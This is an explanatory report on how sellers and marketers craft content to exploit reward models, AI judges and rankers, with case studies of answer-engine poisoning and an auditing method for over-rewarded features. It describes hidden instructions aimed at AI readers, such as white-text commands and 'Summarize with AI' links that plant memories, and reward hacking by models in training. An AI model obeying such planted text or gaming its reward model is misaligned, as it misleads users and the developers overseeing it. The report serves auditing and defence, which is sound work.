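# Supernormal stimuli for AI: how outsiders craft content to exploit reward models, AI judges and rankers

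## What supernormal stimuli are and how AI systems score content

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated input that draws a stronger response than the natural input that shaped that response. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and chiefly from the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who from the 1930s on recorded how animals reacted to crude dummies. It matters for AI because software now picks which web page to cite and which of two answers is better. The software responds to features of a text that usually go with quality, and sellers, authors and search marketers can exaggerate those features.

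### Oversized eggs and a red rod

The best-known dummies are eggs. Some birds lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles. Tinbergen found that these birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots, as the evolutionary psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli*.

A newly hatched herring gull begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which has a red spot. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks responded more strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip than to a lifelike gull's head. Ross-Smith (2009) later used the same kind of rod in her own experiments, described in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*.

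Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an innate reaction depends on a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest. A robin defending its territory attacks a bare tuft of red feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Sign stimuli also add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Male grayling butterflies chase females that are dark, close and fluttering. A pale model that glides past draws few pursuits, but painting it dark or making it flutter raises the number about equally well.

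This can do harm because the response often does not level off at the edge of what the animal meets in nature. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed how animals from insects to humans respond to unfamiliar stimuli, and found two main shapes of curve. The response peaks close to what the animal already knows when the new stimulus only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, but it often keeps climbing well past anything familiar when the stimulus grows more intense. The red rod and the giant egg work because a response fitted to a cue over its natural range keeps rising beyond that range. Animals seldom meet such extreme objects in nature, so the flaw seldom shows. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes experiments that offered printed replica shells to fish that live in snail shells. The most common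 pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated replica on offer, a shell these fish would rarely find in a lake.

Ghirlanda and Enquist also found that these patterns hold whether the animal inherited the response or learned it. They saw no difference in principle between supernormal stimulation and what psychologists call peak shift. In peak shift, an animal trained to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most strongly to something beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Many AI scoring systems also learn from pairs of better and worse examples, but the similarity to peak shift is only an analogy. Experiments on gulls are not evidence about language models, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular AI system over-responds to, say, a confident tone has to test that system.

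The animal studies give good reasons to test which cues matter instead of guessing. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends put about two hundred fake eggs in front of gulls on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds responded to size and shape and cared little about colour or dots, though someone who had read about polka dots would have expected those to matter. Even one animal can rely on different cues for different tasks. Tinbergen's grayling butterflies ignored colour when chasing females but strongly preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers. Exaggeration also sometimes backfires. Cuckoos grow up in other birds' nests, and biologists have long suspected that the nestlings' intense begging acts as a supernormal stimulus on their foster parents. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental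 Care* reports a playback experiment in which cuckoo calls did not make barn swallows bring more food, and the males brought less.

### Three kinds of scorer

In this report, a scorer is any learned model that scores, compares or ranks content. The three kinds are reward models, AI judges and rankers.

A reward model learns from preference comparisons, in which a person saw two responses to the same request and picked one. It then gives any new response a number, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained large language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

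An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares pieces of work, without any such modification to the model. The operator writes instructions, pastes in the work and reads the verdict. Some judges return a mark out of ten. Others only name a winner, and the share of comparisons that a text wins can then serve as its score.

A ranker orders documents, products or tools for a query. Search systems often use two kinds of ranker in sequence. First, a dense retriever converts the query and each passage into separate vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measures how closely the vectors' directions match. A reranker then processes the query and one passage together and predicts how relevant the passage is.

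Reward models, AI judges and rankers all take in a text and return a number, or something that works like one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) builds on this common structure. Failure is easier to define for a scorer than for a chatbot that can write anything, because a worse text should never outscore a better one. The paper's tests took an irrelevant passage, or a response that people had rejected, and altered its words until it came out on top or the search ran out of steps. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted any rise in the score as a failure, since a random sentence cannot improve an answer. This is close to Tinbergen's rule of comparing two dummies that differ only in the feature under study.

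The method can prove that a scorer has a weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the scorer is robust. Tamber and colleagues let their search try 256 altered versions at each step for up to 512 steps, and they report that smaller searches can make a scorer look more robust than it is. The method also requires someone to know which text is worse, which is simple when one passage has nothing to do with the query but much harder when the texts are two research papers.

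### From scores to win rates

What does it mean for one response to score 0.8 more than another? For reward models the standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If A has score s_A and B has score s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/2. If A scores 0.8 higher, e^−0.8 is about 0.449, so the chance is 1/1.449, or about 69%.

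The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between two scores counts. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7.3 means nothing on its own. An auditor can use the same arithmetic to estimate the effect of a trick. For example, if a certain style of formatting adds 0.8 to a response's score without improving its quality, it raises the response's predicted chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one from 50% to 69%. If the response was already ahead by 3 points, the chance rises only from about 95% to about 98%. The trick therefore matters most when scores are close, and even more when a system sorts by score and takes the top result, because then a lead of 0.01 wins every time.

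The developer uses the same formula to train the model, adjusting it for each pair to raise the probability it assigns to the response that people chose. Any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones will help raise that probability, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. A labeler may also reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and the reward model then learns to reward confidence too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that the model approximates human preferences, while the true reward remains unobserved.

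Another gap resembles the case of the gulls. The training objective only rewards the model for putting the pairs in the right order. It doesn't specify how to score a text that is far more confident, or far more elaborately formatted, than anything in the training data. If the score keeps rising for such texts, nothing in the training has corrected it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to push on it. A simple model shows why. Let a text's score be

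s = q + w·f

where q is real quality, f is the amount of some other feature and w is the undeserved credit that the scorer gives for each unit of it. A feature with w above zero is an over-rewarded feature: it raises the score by more than it raises real quality.

This may do no damage as long as nobody is trying to influence the score. Careful authors tend to write tidy pages, so f rises and falls with q, and ranking by s gives much the same order as ranking by q. Suppose, however, that an author has four hours to work on a page and cares only about the score. Raising quality by one point takes twenty hours of research, while adding one unit of the feature takes an hour of reformatting and, with w at 0.5, raises the score by half a point. Four hours of research would therefore add 0.2 points, and four hours of reformatting would add 2. Against a rival whose score was equal beforehand, the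 Bradley-Terry formula gives the author a 55% chance of winning after the research and an 88% chance after the reformatting. The author can notice that reformatting works better without being dishonest or even knowing what w is.

An optimizer generally works on whichever part takes less effort per point. Here that is reformatting whenever w is above 0.05, the ratio of one hour to twenty. The operator of the scorer can therefore send this author back to the research by getting w below 0.05, without reducing it to zero. If a writing tool cuts the hour of reformatting to a minute, w has to be sixty times lower to have the same effect, even though the scorer has not changed.

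The model leaves out some factors that make the problem less serious. Reformatting usually has diminishing returns, and once the easy points are gone, improving quality may again raise the score more for the same effort. If every competitor adds the same two points, their original order returns. Writers who spent their time on substance and left the formatting alone then lose out.

### Outside optimizers and models in training

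Much of what researchers know about gaming scorers comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where no outsider is involved. In RLHF, a developer trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives undeserved credit for some feature, the language model tends to learn to produce it, and its outputs drift towards high scores and away from quality. Researchers call this reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues describe the model in training as an adaptive adversary of its reward model, and discuss it alongside people who plant passages in a search collection to spread advertising or misinformation.

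Outside optimizers and models in training can exploit the same weakness in a scorer, but an auditor should distinguish between them. An outside optimizer is a person or firm that shapes content or feedback to influence the scorer's results but neither builds nor runs the scorer. A model in training is not an outsider, because the developer's own process produces it.

Access also differs. A model in training receives scores for its responses directly and repeatedly, while an outsider may see only where a page ranked or whether a paper was accepted. But an outsider can choose the subject, make up facts, and try something new after the operator fixes the last problem. Some attacks also need the scorer's internal parameters. HotFlip, which Tamber and colleagues use, picks word replacements by computing which swap would raise the score most, so someone who sees only a public ranking cannot run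 it directly.

So the remedies differ too. A developer who finds reward hacking can stop the run, repair the reward model and start again, because the developer controls both the reward model and the model being trained. The operator of a shopping assistant can't retrain the sellers, so it has to make the scorer harder to fool or change what sellers stand to gain. Some work, such as training scorers on adversarial examples, helps in both settings, but a result from one setting does not automatically hold in the other.

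### Four things outsiders do

Outsiders can raise their content's score in several ways, and these methods call for very different reactions. For example, a firm might want an AI shopping assistant to recommend its electric kettle.

The firm might discover that the lid leaks, fix it, and publish the boiling time it measured. An operator should want more of this honest improvement, where the score rises because the product, or the information about it, got better.

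The firm might instead leave the kettle and the facts alone and rewrite the page in a more authoritative voice, with bold headings and a long list of advantages that repeats the same three points. This is presentation-only exploitation, which means raising a score by changing wording or format but not substance. It can be hard to distinguish from honest improvement, because some format changes, such as adding a table that compares boiling times, do help buyers. A useful test is whether a well-informed reader would think the page had improved as much as its score did.

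The firm might instead use false evidence, which means invented facts, reviews or sources placed where a scorer will read them. For example, it might cite a laboratory test that never took place. Or it might use a hidden instruction, which is text that tells an AI system what to conclude and is concealed from people. For example, white text on the page's white background might tell any AI assistant that this kettle is the best choice and must come first.

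Only presentation-only exploitation is a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense, because it exaggerates a cue that the scorer already responds to, as the polka-dot egg does. With false evidence, the scorer is right to give credit for good laboratory tests but wrong to accept this one as genuine, so the remedy is to check sources. A hidden instruction relies on a language model's tendency to sometimes follow instructions in text it was only supposed to evaluate, and it would be equally effective on a page with no good features to exaggerate.

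Real campaigns mix all of these. The kettle firm could fix the lid, hire a copywriter and buy fifty fake reviews in the same week. If the kettle is then recommended twice as often, the operator cannot tell from the increase alone how much of it was deserved.

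## Identifying who can exploit a scorer and what they have already done

An audit of a scorer starts with a list of every place where outsiders' text or clicks can reach it. An auditor can begin with the logs, taking a few dozen inputs from last week and finding out who wrote each stretch of text and whether that person gains from a higher score. System diagrams are less useful because they show databases rather than authors. A product page may be one box in a diagram, but the seller wrote the description, customers wrote the reviews, and anyone may have written the questions underneath.

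Most lists will include some of the seven channels below. A tool description is the text an AI agent reads when choosing which outside program to call. Assistant memory is the set of facts and preferences a chatbot keeps about a user from one conversation to the next.

| Channel | Who gains | Cost of an attempt | When the author sees a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and forum posts | Sellers, publishers, anyone with a reputation to repair | Twenty minutes of writing, or a few dollars for a paid post | Within hours or a day, by asking the AI system |
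| Product listings | Marketplace sellers | Staff time to edit a listing | Within days, from search position and sales |
| Tool descriptions | Developers who earn money or data when agents call their tool | Minutes of editing | Within minutes, if the developer can run the agent too |
| Submitted work | Authors, students, job applicants | Almost nothing once the work exists | After weeks or months, though a similar public model gives a practice score at once |
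| Assistant memory | Firms that want repeated recommendations | A free plug-in for a website | At once on the firm's own account, almost never on a customer's |
| Feedback buttons | Sellers, campaigners, hostile users | One click per vote, plus the accounts to vote from | Seldom, since votes usually matter only when the developer retrains |
| Crawled training data | Anyone who wants a claim repeated widely | Publishing many pages and keeping them online | Months later, when a new model comes out |

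Reported cases support the rows for web pages and assistant memory. The other rows are rough estimates based on how such systems usually work, and an operator should replace them with its own figures.

The last column matters because fast results let an outsider learn by trial and error. A seller who can check the outcome every day can try thirty versions of a page in a month and keep the best. That is far fewer than the hundreds of versions per step in Tamber and colleagues' tests, but it may be enough to find a crude weakness. Researchers who submit a paper wait months for one verdict. They can still practise on a public model that may over-reward the same features, and some have hidden prompts for AI reviewers in their preprints.

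### The market for GEO services

Many sellers pay others to do this work. The target is usually an answer engine, a system that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them. Practitioners call this generative engine optimization (GEO), shaping content so that answer engines select, cite or recommend it.

Prices for GEO services vary widely. In China, packages range from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan, according to 古廿 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, an article on the business site Huxiu. The research group China Media Project cites three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). Listed companies pay roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that vendors meet these companies and their public relations firms before earnings releases to shape chatbots' answers to investors. According to Moraru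 (2026), in *GEO Services Cost*, written for a public relations trade site, Western agencies charge $10,000 to over $50,000 a month, and software that only tracks a brand's appearances in AI answers costs from $29 to over $1,000.

Estimates of the market's size are hard to reconcile. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, cites research that put it at about 250 million yuan ($36 million) in 2025. Caixin Global cites a forecast that it will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031. At that rate, the market would have been worth about $1.3 billion in 2025, more than thirty times the other figure. The smaller figure may cover only China, and the two may also count different services.

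It is also unclear what buyers get for their money. Vendors promise a place in the top three, or that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the tailored version. But 古廿 points out that the answer can change with the model, the wording of the question and the account that asks it. A screenshot therefore proves very little. If a product appears in only one answer in five, a vendor who asks ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one favourable answer to screenshot. A buyer or auditor needs to know how often the product appears over many repetitions.

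Some GEO is honest improvement, which an operator should welcome. 古廿 argues that the valuable kind makes a firm's public information accurate, complete and consistent. Other work is harder to classify. Purcell (2026), in *Marketing to the machines*, relays a report that the news outlets Time and Axios now sell their own prominence in AI answers to advertisers. According to the report, Time is also building a data product for bots that it does not publish on the web, so an auditor who checks only the pages people see would miss it.

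### An invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own little-visited website. He made up a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to appear and some fictitious ones. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it handled the page better or because it was slower to find it.

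The ranking is false evidence, since the contest never took place. It is doubtful that the case also reveals an over-rewarded feature, because Germain's page may well have been the only one on the web that answered the question. Gizmodo noted that search interest in the subject was flat. Such a query is called a data void, meaning that so little content exists on it that one new page can supply the answer. A ranker with a single relevant page will put that page first whatever its score. In the formula from the previous section, s = q + w·f, the undeserved credit w could be zero and Germain's page would still have ranked first.

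The fault in that case lies in a later step, where the answer engine presented the claim as fact without warning users that it rested on one personal website. Google later fixed this answer, and a query by Gizmodo returned an AI Overview stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. But fixing one answer does not close the other voids. Germain had also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and when his Scientific American interviewer searched for them, Google's overview listed two.

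A rival's failure is more informative about scoring because the assistant had two pages to choose between. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page ranking herself first in a different contest, but the assistant she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He guesses that more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that the ranking was false. If he is right, the system counted a debunking as support. But his page was also older, and search engines probably give the BBC's site a lot of weight, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

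### Eleven articles about a wristband

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, devoted part of its annual consumer rights programme to a nonexistent smart wristband called the Apollo-9. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* carries CCTV's account of the demonstration. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and entered absurd specifications for the wristband, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and ratings, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared.

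Two hours later the insider asked one AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. Its answer, which relied on one of the new articles, repeated the specifications and described the wristband as suitable for older users and people interested in their health. So far this is similar to the hot-dog test, because nobody else had written about an Apollo-9.

The insider then published eleven more articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". This time the question was a general request for smart health wristband recommendations that did not mention the Apollo-9. Two models recommended the fictitious product and placed it near the top.

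News reports have confused some of these details. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models recommended the wristband within hours, but in CCTV's account that happened only after the three-day campaign. China Media Project describes the method as embedding hidden instructions, but the articles in the demonstration were false evidence posted in plain view, and CCTV mentions no text telling an AI system what to conclude.

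Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence of an over-rewarded feature. Many real wristbands were competing for the second query, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain the result. The feature is probably apparent agreement among reviewers. A product praised by eight independent reviewers is usually better than one praised by a single reviewer, so a system that gives credit for agreement will often be right. But eight reviews from one program carry no more information than one. The insider told CCTV that the best results come from many articles written from varied angles, because AI models cross-check them. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor, told Caixin Global that a model cannot reliably determine whether agreement across sites reflects a real consensus.

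Each article was false evidence, but the number of articles acted more like an exaggerated cue, as the polka dots did on Tinbergen's eggs. The maker of a real wristband could post the same true facts from eleven accounts and perhaps get a similar boost. Checking the facts would not stop this presentation-only exploitation.

The demonstration still falls well short of a measurement. CCTV did not show what one article would have achieved on the general query. The new articles also had advantages other than their number. They were recent, some were rankings, which suit a request for recommendations, and they described a product that was better on paper than anything on sale. The programme did not name the two models or report how many others the insider had tried. ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, while Alibaba said only that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected.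 An operator could measure the effect of the number of articles by adding one, three or eleven with identical claims to a private copy of its search collection and counting how often the product appears in the answers.

The campaign was probably cheap. The head of the firm that runs Liqing told CCTV that posting sites charge a few tens of yuan per article. At 50 yuan each, eleven articles would cost 550 yuan, or about $80, far below the subscription prices that China Media Project cites. Keeping the position costs more because, according to another vendor, the AI systems change every week and clients need a continuing supply of new articles. That vendor claimed more than 200 clients in one year. By October 2026, China had voluntary standards for GEO that cover contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*).

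### Peptide sellers on Reddit

The first two cases were stunts meant to expose a problem, but the third involves companies with something to sell. On 3 June 2026, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that, according to the volunteer moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were covertly flooding the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The week before, the moderators had banned all new posts on both subjects.

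Sellers most likely posed as ordinary users describing their own results, which would be false evidence. It is a borderline case when a seller posts under a false identity but the information is true, because readers and AI systems will still take the post for an independent opinion, and independence is a large part of what makes a forum worth citing.

The case shows that outsiders can harm a source that scorers rely on even if they never fool a scorer. Honest members can no longer start a discussion of peptides there, so an answer engine that searches the forum will find fewer and older posts. The moderators inferred the motive, and nobody has published a count of the planted posts or tested whether they changed an answer from ChatGPT or Google. Koebler reported later that month on research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently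 make AI agents output spam. This research makes the sellers' plan plausible but doesn't show that it worked.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft security researchers described attempts to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory, which they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts that tried to do this, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

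Most major assistants accept a web address that contains a prompt, so a website can offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with the request already filled in. The companies' prompts typically asked for a summary of an article, then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. If that works, the assistant stores this instruction as if it came from the user. Some prompts loaded whole paragraphs of advertising copy into memory.

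This is a hidden instruction, since a reader would have to hover over the link or look closely at the prompt to notice the added request. It doesn't involve any feature of the company's product or page, so the case doesn't show what a scorer over-rewards. The main difficulty for an auditor is that the reader may ask for a recommendation weeks after the click. By then, every page the assistant retrieves is clean and the bias comes from the reader's profile, so filtering web pages won't help. Microsoft advises users to inspect their stored memories, and security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

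All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They didn't need much skill, because free software can build such buttons. Its promoters market it as a growth hack for AI search.

Microsoft's researchers counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. They note that success varied by assistant and over time. In multiple cases, behaviour that others had reported no longer occurred in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. The count of 50 includes each prompt once, even if it went out in a million emails, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many links to AI assistants the researchers examined.

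### How often it happens and who gets hurt

A journalist's demonstration shows that a trick can work. Measuring how often it works would require choosing the questions in advance, repeating each one many times and reporting the failures too. Notopoulos's failed attempt became known only because Germain's had already made news.

A test closer to this design gave a more reassuring result. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers tend to cover state propaganda, so the chatbots may have had rebuttals to find.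 The same chatbots might do much worse on a question about an obscure clinic or a new supplement if nobody has written a rebuttal.

There is even less evidence of harm. None of the four cases has an identified victim who lost money or health. A criminal case in the United States comes closest to showing such harm. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that a man in Oregon and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, in part by claiming that he played for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. He had posted about this career on several social networks. According to the court filing, some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, and search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he was a player. He also shared a screenshot of a Google AI Overview that described him as one.

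If the allegations are true, false evidence defeated a check that might have saved some of the victims, though it is impossible to tell how many. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the alleged scheme to February 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so the scheme did not need AI answers to start. The women had also met a man who seemed rich and in love with them.

The four main cases also give a skewed picture of what outsiders do. On the most likely reading, three involve false evidence and one involves hidden instructions. None relies on presentation alone, the type of exploitation closest to a supernormal stimulus, probably because reporters and security teams are less able to notice it. Anyone who finds an invented contest or a concealed command can expose it. But a page that states true facts in a tone the scorer over-rewards contains nothing false, so the only way to find its advantage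 is to measure how the score changes when the tone changes.

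## Measuring which features a scorer over-rewards

An auditor can measure how a confident tone affects a scorer's ratings by writing the same page twice, once plainly and once confidently, and comparing the scores. The two versions are a counterfactual pair, meaning they differ in one feature. A difference in score does not prove a fault, because confidence may deserve some credit, so people also have to judge the pairs for quality.

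### The procedure

1. List candidate features. Good places to look are pairs that the scorer got wrong and the habits of outsiders whose content already does well.
2. Take one or two hundred real texts and edit each one to add or remove a single feature.
3. Score both versions.
4. Show the same pairs to people, in random order and without the scores, and ask which version is better.
5. Compare the score gain with the quality gain. Any excess is over-reward.

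The comparison needs a common unit, since people give verdicts and the scorer gives points. For a reward model, the auditor can run the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If a share p of the judges find the edited version better, that equals a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) points, so

over-reward = score gain − ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split is worth 0 points, 60% is worth 0.41 and 80% is worth 1.39. If an AI judge only names winners, the auditor can show it each pair in both orders and convert the win share to points in the same way. A ranker's points have no fixed meaning, so the auditor must first use ordinary pairs that people have already judged to find how large a lead corresponds to a 60% preference. For shopping agents, a more natural unit is the price cut that would have the same effect as the feature.

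Suppose an audit finds that a confident tone adds 0.6 to a reward model's score and a factual error subtracts 0.4. A confident text with the error then scores 0.2 more than a plain, correct one. The probability that the worse text wins is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%.

Suppose that 52% of human judges prefer the confident version when the facts are the same, and 80% prefer the correct version when the tone is the same. Those preferences justify a credit of 0.08 points for confident tone, so the scorer over-rewards it by 0.52. They also justify a penalty of 1.39 points for the error, but the scorer deducts only 0.4. People would pick the confident, wrong text about 21% of the time, compared with 55% for the scorer. Correcting the credit for tone would reduce the scorer's figure to 42%, while correcting the penalty for errors would reduce it to 31%, so an auditor who tested only tone would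 miss the larger fault.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects of tone and accuracy add together. A confident error might lower the score more than a hesitant one, so the auditor should test all four combinations of tone and accuracy. An average can also hide differences between topics, since a gain of 0.6 might come from a modest effect on every page or from a huge effect on medical pages and none elsewhere.

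The number of pairs limits how small an effect the audit can detect. With 200 pairs and one verdict on each, the human share is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, or roughly 0.28 points of score when opinion is evenly split. This precision is enough to distinguish a gain of 0.6 from a deserved gain of zero. With 50 pairs, the uncertainty rises to about 0.55, which is barely enough. Measuring an effect of 0.1 would take around 1,500 pairs.

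### When a pair misleads

Many edits change two features at once. Making a paragraph more confident usually means deleting phrases like "in most cases", which shortens the text and removes information. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RewardExplainer*, a method for explaining a reward model's scores. An AI editor was told to add a question inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. It did so but also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar invitation from a better answer lowered the score by only 0.31, so part of the 2.47-point rise may come from the deletion.

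Editing in both directions, as He and colleagues did, helps expose such cases. The auditor can also make control edits that produce only the side effect. If confident versions are on average 15% shorter, the auditor shortens the original by 15% without changing its tone, then subtracts any resulting gain in score from the gain for confidence.

An AI editor also leaves traces of its own style in everything it rewrites, and the scorer may reward that style. One remedy is the double rewrite, which He and colleagues credit to Reber and colleagues (2024). The editor adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. Both versions carry the editor's style, so comparing them cancels most of that style's effect on the score. People can also write some of the edits by hand to check whether the gain is about the same.

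An AI editor may also change more than it should, especially when removing a feature. When He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini edit responses using a plain instruction, its additions averaged 9.38 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature, but its removals averaged 7.97. Removals improved to 9.32 when a language model first checked that the feature was present and marked the passages containing it. GPT-5-mini scored its own edits. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar scores, but it comes from the same company, so an auditor should still read a sample of the pairs.

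Some features really do signal quality, and the human verdicts measure how much credit they deserve. But a confident tone can sway people too, so the judges should have the correct facts and enough time to use them. A second panel should also choose quickly and without the facts. If 65% of that panel prefer the confident version, which is worth 0.62 points, then a scorer that adds 0.6 for confidence is probably reproducing the taste of the people who labelled its training data. The feature is still over-rewarded, but collecting more labels of the same kind won't fix it.

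How much a scorer should reward a feature also depends on the request. Numbered steps help someone assemble a shelf but add nothing to the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the auditor should report results separately for each kind of request.

### Having a model propose the features

The procedure can only test features that someone has thought of. RewardExplainer (September 2026) uses a language model, the explainer, to suggest features. The explainer reads two responses to the same request and describes behaviours more evident in the higher-scoring one, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

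An AI editor then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. A description passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues used both passing and failing descriptions to train the explainer further, so that more of its descriptions would pass.

They tested the method on three small open reward models, using 300 new pairs and three descriptions for each pair. On a model called FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training and 21% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. The explainer is a useful source of candidates, but more than half of its suggestions fail the test. The test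 also checks only the direction of the change, so a gain of 0.01 counts the same as a gain of 5.

To look for faults, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B, and arrived at six mechanisms that might allow reward hacking. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated AI model. The user says the model used to reach 68% and should now reach about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

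| Mechanism | What the edit does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the content at greater length | Restates in other words that accuracy should be about 70% |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats what the user said | Opens with the earlier 68% figure |
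| Scope broadening | Adds neighbouring topics | Brings in precision and recall, two other measures |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses stronger wording | Changes "can" to "should" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise ranges or caveats | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Any copywriter could apply all six to a product page. But they are only candidates for over-rewarded features, because GPT-5.5 did the filtering to remove mechanisms related to real quality. He and colleagues say they reviewed AI-assisted material by hand, but having independent people judge pairs blind would provide better evidence.

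In the last mechanism, an answer of "68% to 72%" would be more useful than the plain one, because the user had mentioned the variation. The edit instead adds a confidence figure that nothing in the request supports. Made-up numbers like this are false evidence, but a scorer that stopped rewarding stated uncertainty altogether would also stop rewarding accurate ranges that improve an answer.

### What retraining gained and cost

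He and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took ordinary preference data, in which people had chosen one response over another, and rewrote only the rejected response to include one of the mechanisms. Retraining on such pairs teaches a reward model that the added polish does not make a worse answer better. For comparison, they retrained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

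The table gives each model's accuracy in percent before retraining, after retraining on ordinary data, and after retraining on the targeted pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial tricks, while JudgeBench tests general judging ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
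| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Targeted retraining raised resistance on all three models and changed their general judging ability only slightly, with a fall of 1.3 points on RM-Mistral-7B, a fall of 0.4 on Skywork and a rise of 1.7 on FsfairX. But on RewardHackBench, retraining on ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Targeting made more difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two models that were less resistant at the start. Skywork, the most resistant at the start, barely improved on either test.

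RewardHackBench also has a style category, which is probably its closest match to presentation-only exploitation. In that category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary data on any of the three models. The differences are small enough to be chance, but an operator mainly worried about polished sales copy has little reason to expect much from the targeted pairs without testing them on such copy.

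### Unrestricted search for extreme inputs

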